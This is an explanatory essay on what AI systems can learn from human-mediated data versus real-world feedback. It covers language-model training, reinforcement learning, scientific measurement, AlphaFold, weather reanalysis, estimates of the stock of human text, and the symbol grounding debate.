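# Real-world feedback for AI learning and the limits of human-mediated data

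## How AI systems learn, and what counts as data, feedback and a test

Current AI systems learn by adjusting many numbers, called parameters, until their outputs score well on some measure. A language model, the program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, typically has billions of parameters, and people supply most of what its score depends on. They wrote the text it trains on, chose the worked examples and rated many of its answers. Data are human-mediated when a person chose what to observe, described it, selected it for the record or judged it before the system received it. This is a matter of degree, since even an automatic weather station's readings depend on where someone chose to put it. Real-world feedback is a signal that depends on what the system did, such as whether a weld it made holds or cracks. Events outside the computer determine that signal, regardless of what anyone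 thinks of the output.

Researchers disagree about how much a system can learn about the physical world from human-mediated data alone. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025), two researchers known for their work on learning by trial and error, claim that the knowledge systems can gain from human data in mathematics, coding and science is "rapidly approaching a limit", and that further progress needs systems that learn from the consequences of their own actions. Judging this claim requires knowing what a language model does during training.

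### Predicting the next token

Engineers start with random parameters and a large body of text. They split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) lists about 15 trillion tokens for Apertus, 15.6 trillion for Llama 3.1 and 36 trillion for Qwen 3, three models of similar size.

The tutorial *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) uses the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" as an example. The model receives "The quick brown fox" and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which has about 32,000 tokens in the tutorial. The training program then shifts the model's parameters slightly to raise the probability of "jumps", the next token in the text. Next, the model receives "The quick brown fox jumps", and the program does the same for "over". Pretraining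 consists of repeating this procedure across the corpus. *RLP* (2025) traces next-token prediction to Claude Shannon's 1951 work and describes it as still the standard pretraining objective.

The score for each prediction is its surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually occurred. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A model that gave probability 1/8 to the token that occurred pays 3 bits, because 8 is 2 multiplied by itself three times. Probability 1/2 costs 1 bit and certainty costs nothing. A model that spread its probability evenly over 32,000 tokens would pay about 15 bits every time, which is roughly where an untrained one begins. The costs add up along a text. If $p_k$ is the probability that the model gave to the *k*-th token after reading the ones before it, a text of *n* tokens costs

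$$\log_2\frac{1}{p_1}+\log_2\frac{1}{p_2}+\dots+\log_2\frac{1}{p_n}\ \text{bits.}$$

Three tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 take 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits to encode, and the model's probability for the three together is 1/64.

A technique called arithmetic coding can use a model's probabilities to compress text into a file whose length in bits is approximately the sum above, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) concludes that training a model to predict text is the same task as training it to compress text. The task is demanding because predicting text well can take knowledge of its subject. Learning some metallurgy, for example, would help a model encode the numbers in a metallurgy paper in fewer bits.

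But the score measures agreement with the text, and the text can be wrong. Suppose a new alloy starts to melt at 612 °C, but the only paper about it misprints the figure as 621. If the number is a single token, a model that gives probability 1/8 to "621" scores 3 bits, where lower is better. A model that gives 1/8 to the true figure and 1/1,024 to the misprint scores 10. The problem should shrink over many papers, because misprints vary and correct figures agree, but it would not shrink if every paper copied the same error from a handbook.

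### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Pretraining produces a base model, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as generally not yet suited to specific practical uses. The problem is that a base model treats an instruction as text to complete, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains. Given the question "What is the melting point of lead?", it may well continue with more exam questions.

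Fine-tuning on examples deals with this. People assemble pairs of an instruction and a good response, thousands to millions of them according to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), and the model is trained further on those pairs. The training is still next-token prediction, but on a much smaller and better dataset, with the score calculated over the tokens of the response, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) specifies. The model learns whatever people chose to demonstrate.

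Reinforcement learning changes the arrangement. The model now produces a complete answer of its own, by drawing tokens at random according to its own probabilities. Some procedure then gives the answer a number, the reward, and the training program shifts the parameters so that highly rewarded answers become more likely. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) writes the objective for the case in which a program does the scoring:

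$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(q,a)\sim\mathcal{D},\;o\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid q)}\big[r(o,a)\big]$$

Here *q* is a question from the dataset, *a* its reference answer, *o* the model's attempt, and *r* the reward. Training maximizes the average reward over questions and attempts. Fine-tuning uses the same example whatever the model would have produced, whereas in reinforcement learning the reward scores the model's own attempt and doesn't have to come with a better answer.

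The reward can come from a second network that imitates human ratings or from a verifier, a program that checks whether an answer is correct. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says the team used verifiers to train the language model Mellum 2 because a program could unambiguously check the answer to every question in the training set. They therefore didn't need a second network, whose errors might overwhelm the training signal.

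If a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts on average, training can make answers like the successful one more frequent. If its chance of success is one in a million, eight attempts will almost always fail, and training will have nothing to reinforce. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this stage of training, calls reinforcement learning "a sculptor, not a source" because it cannot reinforce an attempt that the model never makes. That seems right for one round of training but is probably too strong for many, because each round changes which attempts are likely, and an answer far out of reach at the start may come within reach later. AlphaProof, a mathematics system that Silver and Sutton discuss, began with around a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more using feedback from a proof checker.

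### Data, feedback, observation, intervention, test

Data are any records that reach the learner. Feedback is a narrower category, limited to signals that depend on what the system did or predicted and that change its later behaviour. A temperature log from a furnace is data but not feedback, because the readings would be the same if the system had never existed. A user's rating of an answer is feedback, because it responds to something the system produced and can be used in training, but the answer has still not been tested in the physical world. If a system sets the current for a welding robot and the seam cracks, the crack is real-world feedback only if it is reported and the report reaches the system.

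The surprisal score in pretraining is a borderline case. It depends on what the model predicted and changes the parameters, so it counts as feedback by this definition. But it is limited feedback, because the text stays the same whatever the model predicts, and a wrong prediction never adds a new fact. The same is true of a model that learns to predict the thermometer log. The furnace determined those numbers, so the model gets indirect correction from the furnace, but only about the temperatures that somebody recorded.

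The name of a training method does not determine what kind of feedback a system gets. In *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025), the model predicts the next segment of an internet text and is rewarded for matching what the writer wrote. This is reinforcement learning, but the reward includes no feedback from the world outside the stored text.

Observation and intervention differ in whether the investigator influences what happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) illustrates the ordinary distinction with a berry. Looking at its colour and shape on the vine is observation, while pressing out its juice and adding reagents to detect copper is an experiment. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, a short note on the theory of causation associated with the computer scientist Judea Pearl, writes *P(y | x)* for the probability of *y*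 given that one sees *x*, and *P(y | do(x))* for the probability of *y* given that one sets *x*. A shop's sales records show what customers bought at the prices it charged, but on their own they do not show what would happen if the shop doubled its prices, because customers may react to the change.

A learning system observes when it receives data about events it did not influence, and it intervenes when it sets a variable in the world and records what follows. When a chemist heats a sample and publishes the result, she has intervened, but a model that trains on her paper has only observed, though it may still learn what her intervention revealed. The distinction is not perfectly sharp even in science. The encyclopedia mentions researchers who surrounded the Great Pyramid with particle detectors and used naturally occurring cosmic rays to image its interior, and it suggests that whether to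 call this an experiment hardly matters for understanding how the method produces knowledge.

A test compares a prediction made beforehand with a result that does not depend on it, so the prediction can fail. The same encyclopedia entry describes a case from the history of physics. Hans Pettersson's assistants watched a screen for faint flashes, which were taken as signs of charged particles from silicon and other elements under radioactive bombardment. Researchers in Ernest Rutherford's laboratory, doing similar work, saw no such flashes. James Chadwick, a colleague of Rutherford's, visited Pettersson's laboratory and secretly switched the apparatus between its normal state and one in which no particle could reach the screen. The assistants reported flashes at nearly the same rate in both. Their notes were data, and Chadwick's switching was an intervention. His comparison of the two rates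 tested the claim that the flashes came from particles, and the claim failed.

Tests and feedback often go together, but either can occur without the other. If researchers give a finished model an exam and only report the result, they have tested it without giving it feedback, because its parameters don't change. A thumbs-up for a birthday poem is feedback but not a test, because the poem contains no prediction.

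### Four ways to find a melting point

A system that needs the melting point of a new alloy might read it in a paper, compute it in a simulator, ask an expert or melt a sample.

The paper would give the AI system a conclusion. Bogen and Woodward (1988) point out in *Saving the Phenomena* that nobody determines the melting point of lead from a single thermometer reading. Repeated readings of the same sample differ slightly, and experimenters infer the melting point from the scatter, reporting something like 327.5 ± 0.1 °C. Suppose five readings for the alloy are 611.8, 612.4, 611.9, 612.6 and 612.3. Their mean is 612.2, with a standard error (the usual measure of how far a mean is likely to be off) of about 0.15. None of the five readings was 612.2, and the true value, 612, is slightly lower than the mean. A reader of the paper gets "612.2 ± 0.15" and benefits from the experimenters' skill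 with the furnace without having to learn it, but the paper may omit the individual readings. If the alloy is new enough, the only papers available will be about similar alloys.

A simulator, a program that computes what would happen in a modelled world, has no such gap. The system can get a result for any composition the program covers, including ones nobody has made, and can get a thousand results in a morning. But each result follows from knowledge people already had, or from a curve somebody fitted to old measurements. If the program leaves out a compound that forms in the real alloy and lowers its melting point, every run will miss that effect. Silver and Sutton count measurements from a materials simulator among their "grounded" rewards, meaning signals that come from the environment rather than from human opinion. That is reasonable in that nobody rates the result, but the real alloy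 has no influence on it either, so it is not real-world feedback in the sense used here.

The expert might say "around 600, I'd guess, and keep the air out or it will oxidize". Her estimate is rough, but her warning could be more useful and may not be in print anywhere. If the system shows her its own figure and she shakes her head, that is feedback of the kind Silver and Sutton call prejudgement, a rating given before anyone knows the consequences.

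Melting a sample gives the system raw, scattered readings for a piece of metal that perhaps nobody has measured before. If the system predicted a melting point of 650, the readings will show that it was wrong, whatever the paper, the program and the expert suggested. This method is slow and costs money. Its results depend on the metal itself, which sets it apart from the other sources, but they also depend on people and their assumptions. Bogen and Woodward describe a standard procedure in which powdered metal goes into a thin glass tube with a sensor on the outside, and an observer notes the temperature when the tube changes colour. Because of the gap between metal and sensor, the measured temperature differs somewhat from the metal's, and no observer catches the exact moment of the change. Any use of the reading also relies on a theory of how thermometers work.

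### Where the disagreements lie

Arguments about whether AI systems need contact with the real world tend to run four questions together:

1. Where does a system's information about the physical world come from, and what drops out on the way?
2. Do its predictions have to face tests, or can it learn from records alone?
3. Does it have to act, or is watching enough?
4. What happens when the supply of new information stops?

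The answers can differ. Astronomers test their theories on eclipses without being able to move the moon, so testing does not require action. A system can also run experiments and learn nothing if no one feeds the results back. In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) argue that predicting a signal does not require grounding, the connection between symbols and the things they stand for. They take the success of language models as proof. They argue that understanding causes does require interaction, because an agent has to find out which of its actions change what, but that the environment can be entirely digital. Their argument is conceptual, with no experiment behind it, and depends on their definition of intelligence. They treat physical intuition as unnecessary for intelligence, which leaves open how a purely digital agent would fare with the alloy.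 Silver and Sutton ask for more than a digital environment, because they think an agent that cannot check its inherited assumptions against real-world data will become an "echo chamber" of what people already know.

The fourth question, the least familiar, concerns a system whose data end the day before anyone melts the new alloy. The system has the papers on similar alloys, a simulator and unlimited computing time, but no reading from the new alloy. Whether it could still arrive at 612, and how it would tell 612 from an equally well-argued 640, depends on how much the old records determine about the new alloy.

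## The routes by which facts about the physical world reach an AI system

People can come between a physical event and an AI model at five points. They choose what to observe, build the instrument, encode the result, select what to keep, and judge what the model produces.

The new alloy illustrates all five. Somebody chooses to melt it rather than one of thousands of other possible mixtures. Somebody has built the temperature sensor, which has a certain range and response time. The experimenters encode what happens, perhaps by rounding the readings to a tenth of a degree and writing "slight discoloration" beside one of them. They may drop a run because the furnace door was open. Much later, a model outputs 612 °C, and somebody either judges that it sounds right or compares it with a measurement.

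Selection is the easiest of these to overlook, because the missing records leave no trace in the data. The Large Hadron Collider produces more data than people and current algorithms can handle, so physicists discard much of it. In *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science*, Harris (2025) reports that Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad, a particle physicist who works at the collider, sometimes lies awake wondering whether they are throwing away a discovery. Web text is also selected. FineWeb-Edu, a widely used training corpus, consists of pages rated as educational by a classifier that learned from a language model's ratings. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) drops every page collected in 2023 or later from that corpus to limit the amount of machine-written text, a cutoff that would also exclude accurate pages, such as one from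 2024 that gives a correct melting point.

The table scores eight routes on the five points. "Once" means people settle the matter in advance, through a device, rule or program that then runs without them. "Each time" means someone decides case by case. The entries describe typical cases, and some are debatable.

| Route | Choosing what to observe | Building the instrument | Encoding the result | Selecting what to keep | Judging the output |
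|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | Each time: the writer | Often nobody: the writer's own senses | Each time: the writer | Each time: publishers. Once: filters | Once: match with the text. Each time: human raters |
| Photographs and video | Each time: whoever aims the camera | Once: lens and sensor | Once: camera software. Each time: captions | Each time: whoever uploads | Once: match with the image or caption |
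| Instrument archives | Once: site and schedule | Once | Once: calibration | Once: error checks | Once: match with the reading |
| Vehicle and robot logs | Each time: driver or demonstrator | Once: sensors | Once: log format. Each time: labels | Once: upload rules | Once: match with the human's action, or a measure of success |
| Code execution | Once: the set of tasks | Once: computer and interpreter | Once: output format | Once: logging rules | Once: test suite |
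| Simulators | Once: the scenarios | Once: the equations | Once: the variables | Once: logging rules | Once: programmed reward |
| Laboratory results | Each time: the experimenter | Once | Each time: notes and papers | Each time: authors and journals | Once: match with the measurement |
| User behaviour | Once: what the product logs | Once: the product | Once: log format | Once: retention rules | Each time: the user |

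Every route involves people, though an automated laboratory can change some of the "each time" entries for laboratory results to "once" by letting software pick the next sample. Adding up the scores would be misleading, because the table counts human decisions rather than the amount of physical information that gets through. A simulator, for example, needs people to intervene only once in every column, less often than laboratory results do, but it adds no new measurements. Code execution has a similar limit. A crash is a fact about the program regardless of anyone's opinion, but it provides no information about alloys.

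### Protein structures

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. People sometimes cite it as proof that AI can learn about nature without human knowledge, and sometimes as proof that AI depends on human data. Both readings are tempting because of the material it was trained on.

The 2020 version, AlphaFold 2, learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that opened in 1971 and held more than 170,000 structures by 2020. For most entries, researchers purified and crystallized a protein, fired X-rays at the crystal and recorded the pattern of scattered rays. They used that pattern to compute a map of where the electrons are, then fitted a model of the atoms into the map. The archive's coordinates are therefore an interpretation, because researchers had to decide how to fit the atoms where the map was blurred. People also chose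 which proteins to study, often for their importance in medicine.

But the researchers could not put the atoms wherever they liked. Anyone can compute the scattering pattern that a proposed structure would produce and compare it with the recorded one, and a badly wrong structure will usually fit badly. Because the recorded patterns constrained the structures, extensive human handling did little damage, and the archive is very different from a collection of 170,000 expert opinions about protein shapes.

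AlphaFold 2 entered a contest that uses protein structures that laboratories have solved but not yet published. Entrants submit predictions, and the organisers score them by comparison with the experimental results, not by human impressions of quality. AlphaFold 2's median score in 2020 was 92.4 out of 100, where scores around 90 are roughly comparable to experimental accuracy.

Some kinds of protein are scarce in the archive because they are hard to crystallize. Others have floppy stretches with no fixed shape, which leave little or no trace in the electron map, so the archive has gaps where they should be. AlphaFold usually and sensibly gives such stretches low confidence, but it cannot learn from the archive how they move.

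AlphaFold's second source, large databases of protein sequences that machines had read from the genes of many organisms, involved far less human interpretation. Two positions in a protein that tend to change together across species are probably in contact in the folded shape, because a change at one often requires a compensating change at the other. Evolution left evidence of these contacts in the sequences, and sequencing machines recorded it without anyone describing the contacts.

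### Weather records

Weather models are a harder case, because much of the data they learn from was never measured. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, learned from ERA5, an hourly reconstruction of the world's weather since 1940, produced by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). ERA5 gives temperature, wind and other quantities for every cell of a grid that covers the globe and extends high into the atmosphere. Weather stations, ships, balloons, aircraft and satellites have sampled only some of those cells, and a physics model fills in the rest.

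The procedure, called reanalysis, runs in cycles. The physics model makes a short forecast from the last known state, and an algorithm then pulls the forecast towards whatever observations exist, giving more weight to the more reliable ones. The adjusted state is the starting point for the next forecast. For a single temperature with a single thermometer, the adjustment is

$$x_{\text{new}} = x_{\text{forecast}} + K\,(y - x_{\text{forecast}}),\qquad K=\frac{\sigma_f^2}{\sigma_f^2+\sigma_o^2}$$

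where *y* is the reading, $\sigma_f$ the typical error of the forecast and $\sigma_o$ the typical error of the thermometer. Suppose that the model forecasts 10 °C with a typical error of 2 degrees, and the thermometer reads 13 °C with a typical error of 1. Then *K* is 4/5 and the record gets 12.4 °C, a temperature that neither the model nor the thermometer produced. ERA5 solves a far larger version of this problem, with millions of observations at once, so that a reading in one place also corrects the cells around it. Over a stretch of the Southern Ocean in the 1940s, with hardly any observations near, the record is mostly physics model.

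GraphCast learned from this record to predict the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead, given the current state and the one six hours earlier. It produces a ten-day forecast by feeding its predictions back in. Its developers trained it on data from 1979 to 2017, and in their evaluation it beat ECMWF's leading physics-based forecast on about 90% of 1,380 measures. No one described the weather in words at any stage, but the physics model brought a great deal of human knowledge about how air and water move into the training data, along with some of the model's mistakes. ERA5's rainfall figures come mainly from the physics model's short forecasts, so a system that learns rain from ERA5 partly learns how that model simulates rain. The evaluation had a related weakness, since it scored GraphCast against ERA5 rather than raw measurements.

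Some later weather forecasting systems rely less on physics models. Aardvark Weather, which researchers at Cambridge and several partner institutions published in 2025, turns observations from stations, ships, balloons and satellites into a forecast without running a physics model. Its developers still used the ERA5 reanalysis as a training target before tuning the system on weather station readings. GraphDOP, an experimental system from ECMWF, learns to predict future observations from past ones without any reanalysis. This avoids the physics model's errors but also loses its help where sensors are sparse, and whether that is a good exchange probably depends on how many sensors there are. People still chose the satellites' orbits and the wavelengths that the instruments detect.

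### A webcam

In 1991 researchers at the University of Cambridge pointed a camera at a coffee pot so that colleagues elsewhere in the building could check whether there was any coffee before walking to it. The camera produced a small grey picture a few times a minute, whether or not anything had happened, without anyone describing or interpreting the scene.

The record was still highly selective. Someone had aimed the camera at the pot and not at the door, so the pictures would have been useless for learning who drank the coffee. They showed roughly how full the pot was but not how hot. A system trained on a year of them could learn the level of the coffee at most hours of the day, but not that coffee cools. A better lens or more pictures would not help, because an ordinary camera doesn't measure temperature.

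Scientific American describes a team that trained a simple model to match words to images using 61 hours of everyday video and sound from a camera on a child's head. The child helped choose what the camera recorded by turning to look at things. The images had no labels, so the model got the words from people talking nearby. Even this seemingly unmediated recording therefore included human description, which the model needed in order to learn words. The result still shows that a model can learn something without an enormous dataset, since 61 hours is about 0.4% of the time a four-year-old has been awake.

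### What a child sees and what a model reads

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and a critic of learning from text alone, has used the waking life of a four-year-old to argue that text carries too little information. His estimate exists in more than one version. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, records one that assumes 16,000 waking hours in four years, two eyes with a million nerve fibres each, and 10 bytes per second along each fibre:

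$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2{,}000{,}000 \times 10 \approx 1.15\times 10^{15}\ \text{bytes}$$

The child receives about 50 times as much data as a language model trained on 10 trillion tokens of about 2 bytes each ($2\times 10^{13}$ bytes in total).

The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports a newer, more modest version of the comparison. In it, the text amounts to about $10^{14}$ bytes, which would take a person 400,000 years to read, and the child has taken in about the same amount through vision. With the same hours and number of nerve fibres, the child's total requires a rate of roughly 1 byte per fibre per second. That assumed rate and the growth of training sets explain most of the difference between the version that puts the child far ahead and the one that puts the child level. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on a pair of models from the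 Chinese developer DeepSeek, gives 33 trillion training tokens for the larger one. At 4 bytes per token, that is $1.3\times 10^{14}$ bytes, slightly more than the child's total in the newer version.

The main objection is that raw bytes are highly redundant. A child who looks at a wall for a minute receives millions of bytes per second but learns almost nothing after the first glance. Estimates of the information that the eyes send to the brain range from about 1 to 10 million bits per second, or between $7\times 10^{12}$ and $7\times 10^{13}$ bytes over 16,000 hours. Text is also redundant, so a fair comparison has to compress both sides. Good language models can compress English to roughly 1 bit per character, an eighth of its usual size, which reduces DeepSeek's training text to about $1.6\times 10^{13}$ bytes. On these figures, all of them rough, the child receives between half and four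 times as much information as the model.

LeCun replies, as Le's notes also record, that a system needs redundancy to learn by predicting one part of its data from another. This is true, since random noise has no redundancy and nobody can learn to predict it, but some redundancy is less useful for learning. When a ball rolls behind a chair and comes out on the other side, the first half of the event helpfully makes the second half predictable. The thousandth minute of looking at a wall is also redundant, but less helpfully so. A count of bytes cannot distinguish these kinds of redundancy, so it cannot settle how much there is to learn from either source.

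A comment on the online essay *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that any chart comparing sighted people with language models should also include blind and deafblind people, and should count the images that leading models train on as well as their text. Blind children receive almost none of LeCun's $10^{14}$ bytes and still come to understand objects, places and causes, which is hard to explain if the volume of visual data matters most. The broader claim that children learn from something other than text is easier to reconcile with this, since blind children handle things and move around among them.

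### The stock of human text

If text has been the main route so far, the supply of it matters. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, a paper that they revised in 2024, estimated how much public human-written text exists and when language models would have used it all. They started from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages, with 7,000 bytes of plain text on an average page and 4 bytes to a token:

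$$\frac{250\times 10^{9}\times 7{,}000}{4}\approx 4.4\times 10^{14}\ \text{tokens}$$

The median estimate for the amount of text on the internet is 510 trillion tokens, or about $2\times 10^{15}$ bytes, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion tokens. The Next Web gives the total as $10^{14}$ bytes, which is closer to the amount of text used to train one large model.

Villalobos and colleagues estimated that developers could use 10% to 40% of the indexed web for training, after removing duplicates, without much loss of performance. They also estimated that training on the same text more than once has the same effect as having 3 to 5 times as much text. If a fifth of the text is usable and repetition multiplies it by four, the effective stock is about 400 trillion tokens, close to the figure they use in their projection. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the paper,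 gives 300 trillion in its summary, *Will we run out of data?*, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

"Will We Run Out of Data?" forecast that language models would use the whole effective stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median, or about a year earlier if developers trained models on more text than is optimal for their size. At the time of the forecast, the largest datasets held 10 to 15 trillion tokens, and datasets were growing about 2.4 times a year. The paper's 2022 version had expected high-quality text to run out before 2026. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could do better than hand-picked collections, which greatly enlarged the supply of usable text.

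The window opened in 2026, and no developer has published a training run close to 300 trillion tokens. DeepSeek's 33 trillion is about a ninth of that. If datasets grew 2.4 times a year from there, they would reach 300 trillion around the end of 2028, very near the original median. But published sizes are no longer growing nearly that fast. Epoch AI reports growth of 3.7 times a year in its dataset tracker, which lists 36 trillion tokens for Alibaba's Qwen3 in April 2025, slightly more than DeepSeek used in 2026. At that rate, the largest datasets would have reached about 130 trillion tokens by April 2026.

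One entry in the tracker does reach that level. It lists 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a model from August 2025, but this is probably an estimate rather than a count. The tracker lists only 23 trillion for the smaller model that OpenAI released the same day, and the larger figure is close to the result of dividing the estimated training computation by six operations for each of the model's 5.1 billion active parameters. That method would overstate the number of tokens if some of the computation went to other stages of training. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic generally don't publish token counts for their leading models, so the largest training sets may be bigger than any public figure.

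Rogelberg (2025), in *Elon Musk says AI has already gobbled up all human-produced data*, reported Musk's claim in January 2025 that the supply had already run out. The claim is hard to reconcile with these estimates for all human-made text, but easier to defend for good text that developers can readily get, because the 300 trillion counts repeated passes as extra text. Without repetition, 10% to 40% of 510 trillion is between 51 and 204 trillion tokens, and 33 trillion would be between a sixth and two thirds of that. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) cites a finding that the gains from repetition shrink after about four passes, and treats text, rather than computing power, as the main bottleneck now.

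*From AGI to ASI* (2026) similarly says that models are growing faster than the world's supply of new text that improves them, and it names simulation and learning through interaction as data sources that could grow along with computing power. Villalobos and colleagues also expected developers to find ways round the shortage, and they were optimistic about machine-written text in fields where programs can check it, such as mathematics. They thought that learning from users, sensors or real experiments would "probably become necessary at some point" for models to go beyond what people know about the physical world. This need is largely separate from the shortage, because no amount of text from people who have never melted a particular alloy would contain a measurement of it.

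### Accurate people and blind sensors

Training on human-mediated data cannot recover a fact that nobody observed and that nothing in the record depends on. Human mediation does not necessarily make the data less accurate, however. A handbook's melting point for lead, 327.5 °C, has passed through experimenters, authors, editors and typesetters, but the handbook is still a better source than a badly calibrated thermometer connected directly to the computer.

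In *The Robot Data Factory*, a proposal for collecting robot data on a large scale, Haddadin, Laptev and colleagues (2026) write $\Xi(t)$ for the complete physical state of a robot, the objects it handles and its surroundings at time *t*. The log of an episode contains only $\mathcal{O}(\Xi(t))$, where $\mathcal{O}$ stands for everything that sensors and human annotators capture. If two different events give the same $\mathcal{O}$, no learner can distinguish them using the log alone. Suppose a welding robot records its joint angles, its motor currents and a video of the seam. A sound weld and a weld with a crack deep inside can produce identical files. A welder who taps the seam, hears a dull note and types "bad one" adds information that all the sensors missed, which is why the paper includes annotations in $\mathcal{O}$. It also notes that a failed attempt can be excellent data if the log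 records how and why it failed.

Accurate readings taken by hand revealed the Antarctic ozone hole, which an automatic system nearly missed. In 1985 three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone above their station at Halley Bay fell steeply each spring. Their evidence came from a ground instrument operated by station staff and a series of readings going back to the 1950s. A NASA satellite had been measuring ozone over all of Antarctica since 1978. Its sensor had detected the low values, but the processing software flagged readings below a set threshold as probable errors because nobody had expected ozone to fall so far. When NASA's scientists went back over the flagged readings, they found that the hole covered most of the continent.

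## What human writing preserves about the world and what it leaves out

Some linguists and philosophers argue that a language model trained only on text cannot learn what words mean, however much text it is trained on, because it never encounters the things the words refer to, such as coconuts and bears. If they are right, the coming shortage of text matters less than it seems, because more text would not teach a model what words mean.

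### The dictionary and the octopus

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad imagined learning Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Each definition contains more unfamiliar words, which the learner then has to look up. People who decipher ancient scripts manage something similar, but they already know a language and a good deal about the world. Harnad thought that a learner with no first language would move endlessly from one unfamiliar word to another. The symbol grounding problem is how symbols can have meaning for the system that uses them, not only for the people who read its output.

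*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad was criticizing programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and that he was hopeful about a solution. He proposed that a system connect its elementary words to what its senses detect and build the rest from those. Someone who can recognize horses and stripes, and who reads that a zebra is a horse with stripes, could identify a zebra on first seeing one. Only the elementary words need a direct connection to the world, so a great deal can still be learned from text.

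Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied the problem to language models. Their argument has four premises:

1. A language model's training data contain only form, such as marks on a page or characters in a file.
2. Meaning is a relation between forms and something outside language.
3. A learner cannot work out a relation from data that show only one side of it.
4. More data of the same kind do not help.

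"Climbing towards NLU" defines meaning as a set of pairs, $M \subseteq E \times I$, each containing an expression *e* and an intention *i* that a speaker can use *e* to convey. For example, "Open the window!" is paired with the intention to have a particular window opened, and understanding the sentence means getting from *e* to *i*. The training data contain an enormous number of expressions but none of the intentions paired with them.

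"Climbing towards NLU" describes a thought experiment in which two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns to predict B's replies, then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. The octopus manages small talk well, but when A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B's version turned out, it cannot build one because it doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to. It replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did, and A may be satisfied. When a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks for help, the octopus cannot give useful advice.

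Bender and Koller gave the bear emergency as a prompt to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which responded, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give usable advice about bears, so the example turned out to be a poor forecast of what chatbots could write. They can also identify a coconut in a photograph, but that doesn't contradict the argument, because they trained on images with captions. Bender and Koller accept that a model could learn meaning from text combined with such data.

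### Does text contain only form?

Bender and Koller also imagine a model that trains on all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, and then has to run a program. They say it would fail, because code alone does not show what programs do. Colleagues objected that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, short checks that pair an input with the expected output. Bender and Koller conceded the point, but only for a learner built to recognize and interpret the tests.

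That condition seems too strict. Suppose a file defines a function that doubles a number, and a test further down expects 8 for the input 4. A model trained to predict the file token by token will predict the "8" better if it has learned what the function does, and no one has to label the tests. Ordinary writing contains similar pairs, such as a recipe followed by a complaint that the cake sank. These are still words, so the strict version of the premise still holds. But some of the words report what happened, and they come after the text they bear on, so connecting them to that text helps the model predict them.

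### Does meaning require reference?

Others reject the premise that meaning is a relation to things outside language. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that a concept's meaning lies mostly in its role among other concepts. Their example is a postage stamp. A country could make its stamps out of clear glass, sell them only online, or print them larger than a house, and people would still recognize them as stamps. Nobody has considered all these possible objects, so they can't fix the concept. In every case, though, someone pays for the stamp and attaches it to a letter to get the letter delivered. Similarly, most people who use *f* = *ma* can say little about what force and mass ultimately are, but they know how the two relate to acceleration.

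*Agentic Large Language Models* attributes a different reply to Mandelkern and Linzen, that words need reference but individual speakers don't have to establish it themselves. People can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without having seen it because they belong to a community that has long used the name, and a model that learns from the community's writing may inherit the reference. About half of the language-processing researchers surveyed in 2022 agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense, but *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still teaches that text is ungrounded.

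Part of this disagreement is about the word "meaning", and that part matters less for physical knowledge than it might appear. From enough messages, the octopus could learn that coconuts float and crack when they hit rocks. It could then correctly predict that a raft of coconuts would float, which fits Piantadosi and Hill's view, but still be unable to pick out a coconut on the seabed, which fits Bender and Koller's. Piantadosi and Hill grant that the octopus doesn't know what a coconut looks like, and they treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role.

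### Can a learner recover what produced the text?

The premise that one side of a relation reveals nothing about the other is the weakest of the four, because effects often carry information about their causes. Piantadosi and Hill compare learning from text to working out gravity from the moon's movements, which is possible because gravity produced them. They also cite a mathematical result on recovering the state of a system from a single measured quantity. For example, predicting a pendulum's motion requires both its position and its velocity, and a single reading of position doesn't give the velocity. But if the pendulum is at its lowest point now and was one centimetre to the left a moment ago, it must be moving right. Two successive positions contain roughly the same information as position and velocity, so a record of one quantity can reveal a second that nobody measured.

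Similarly, Piantadosi and Hill note that AlphaFold, the protein-structure system, often arranges a protein correctly around a zinc ion, although its training data contained no zinc ions. The data did include the positions of the surrounding atoms, which the ions had affected. A system could not recover the pendulum's colour this way, because colour has no effect on how the pendulum swings. It is uncertain how far this comparison extends to writing, because writers choose what to record.

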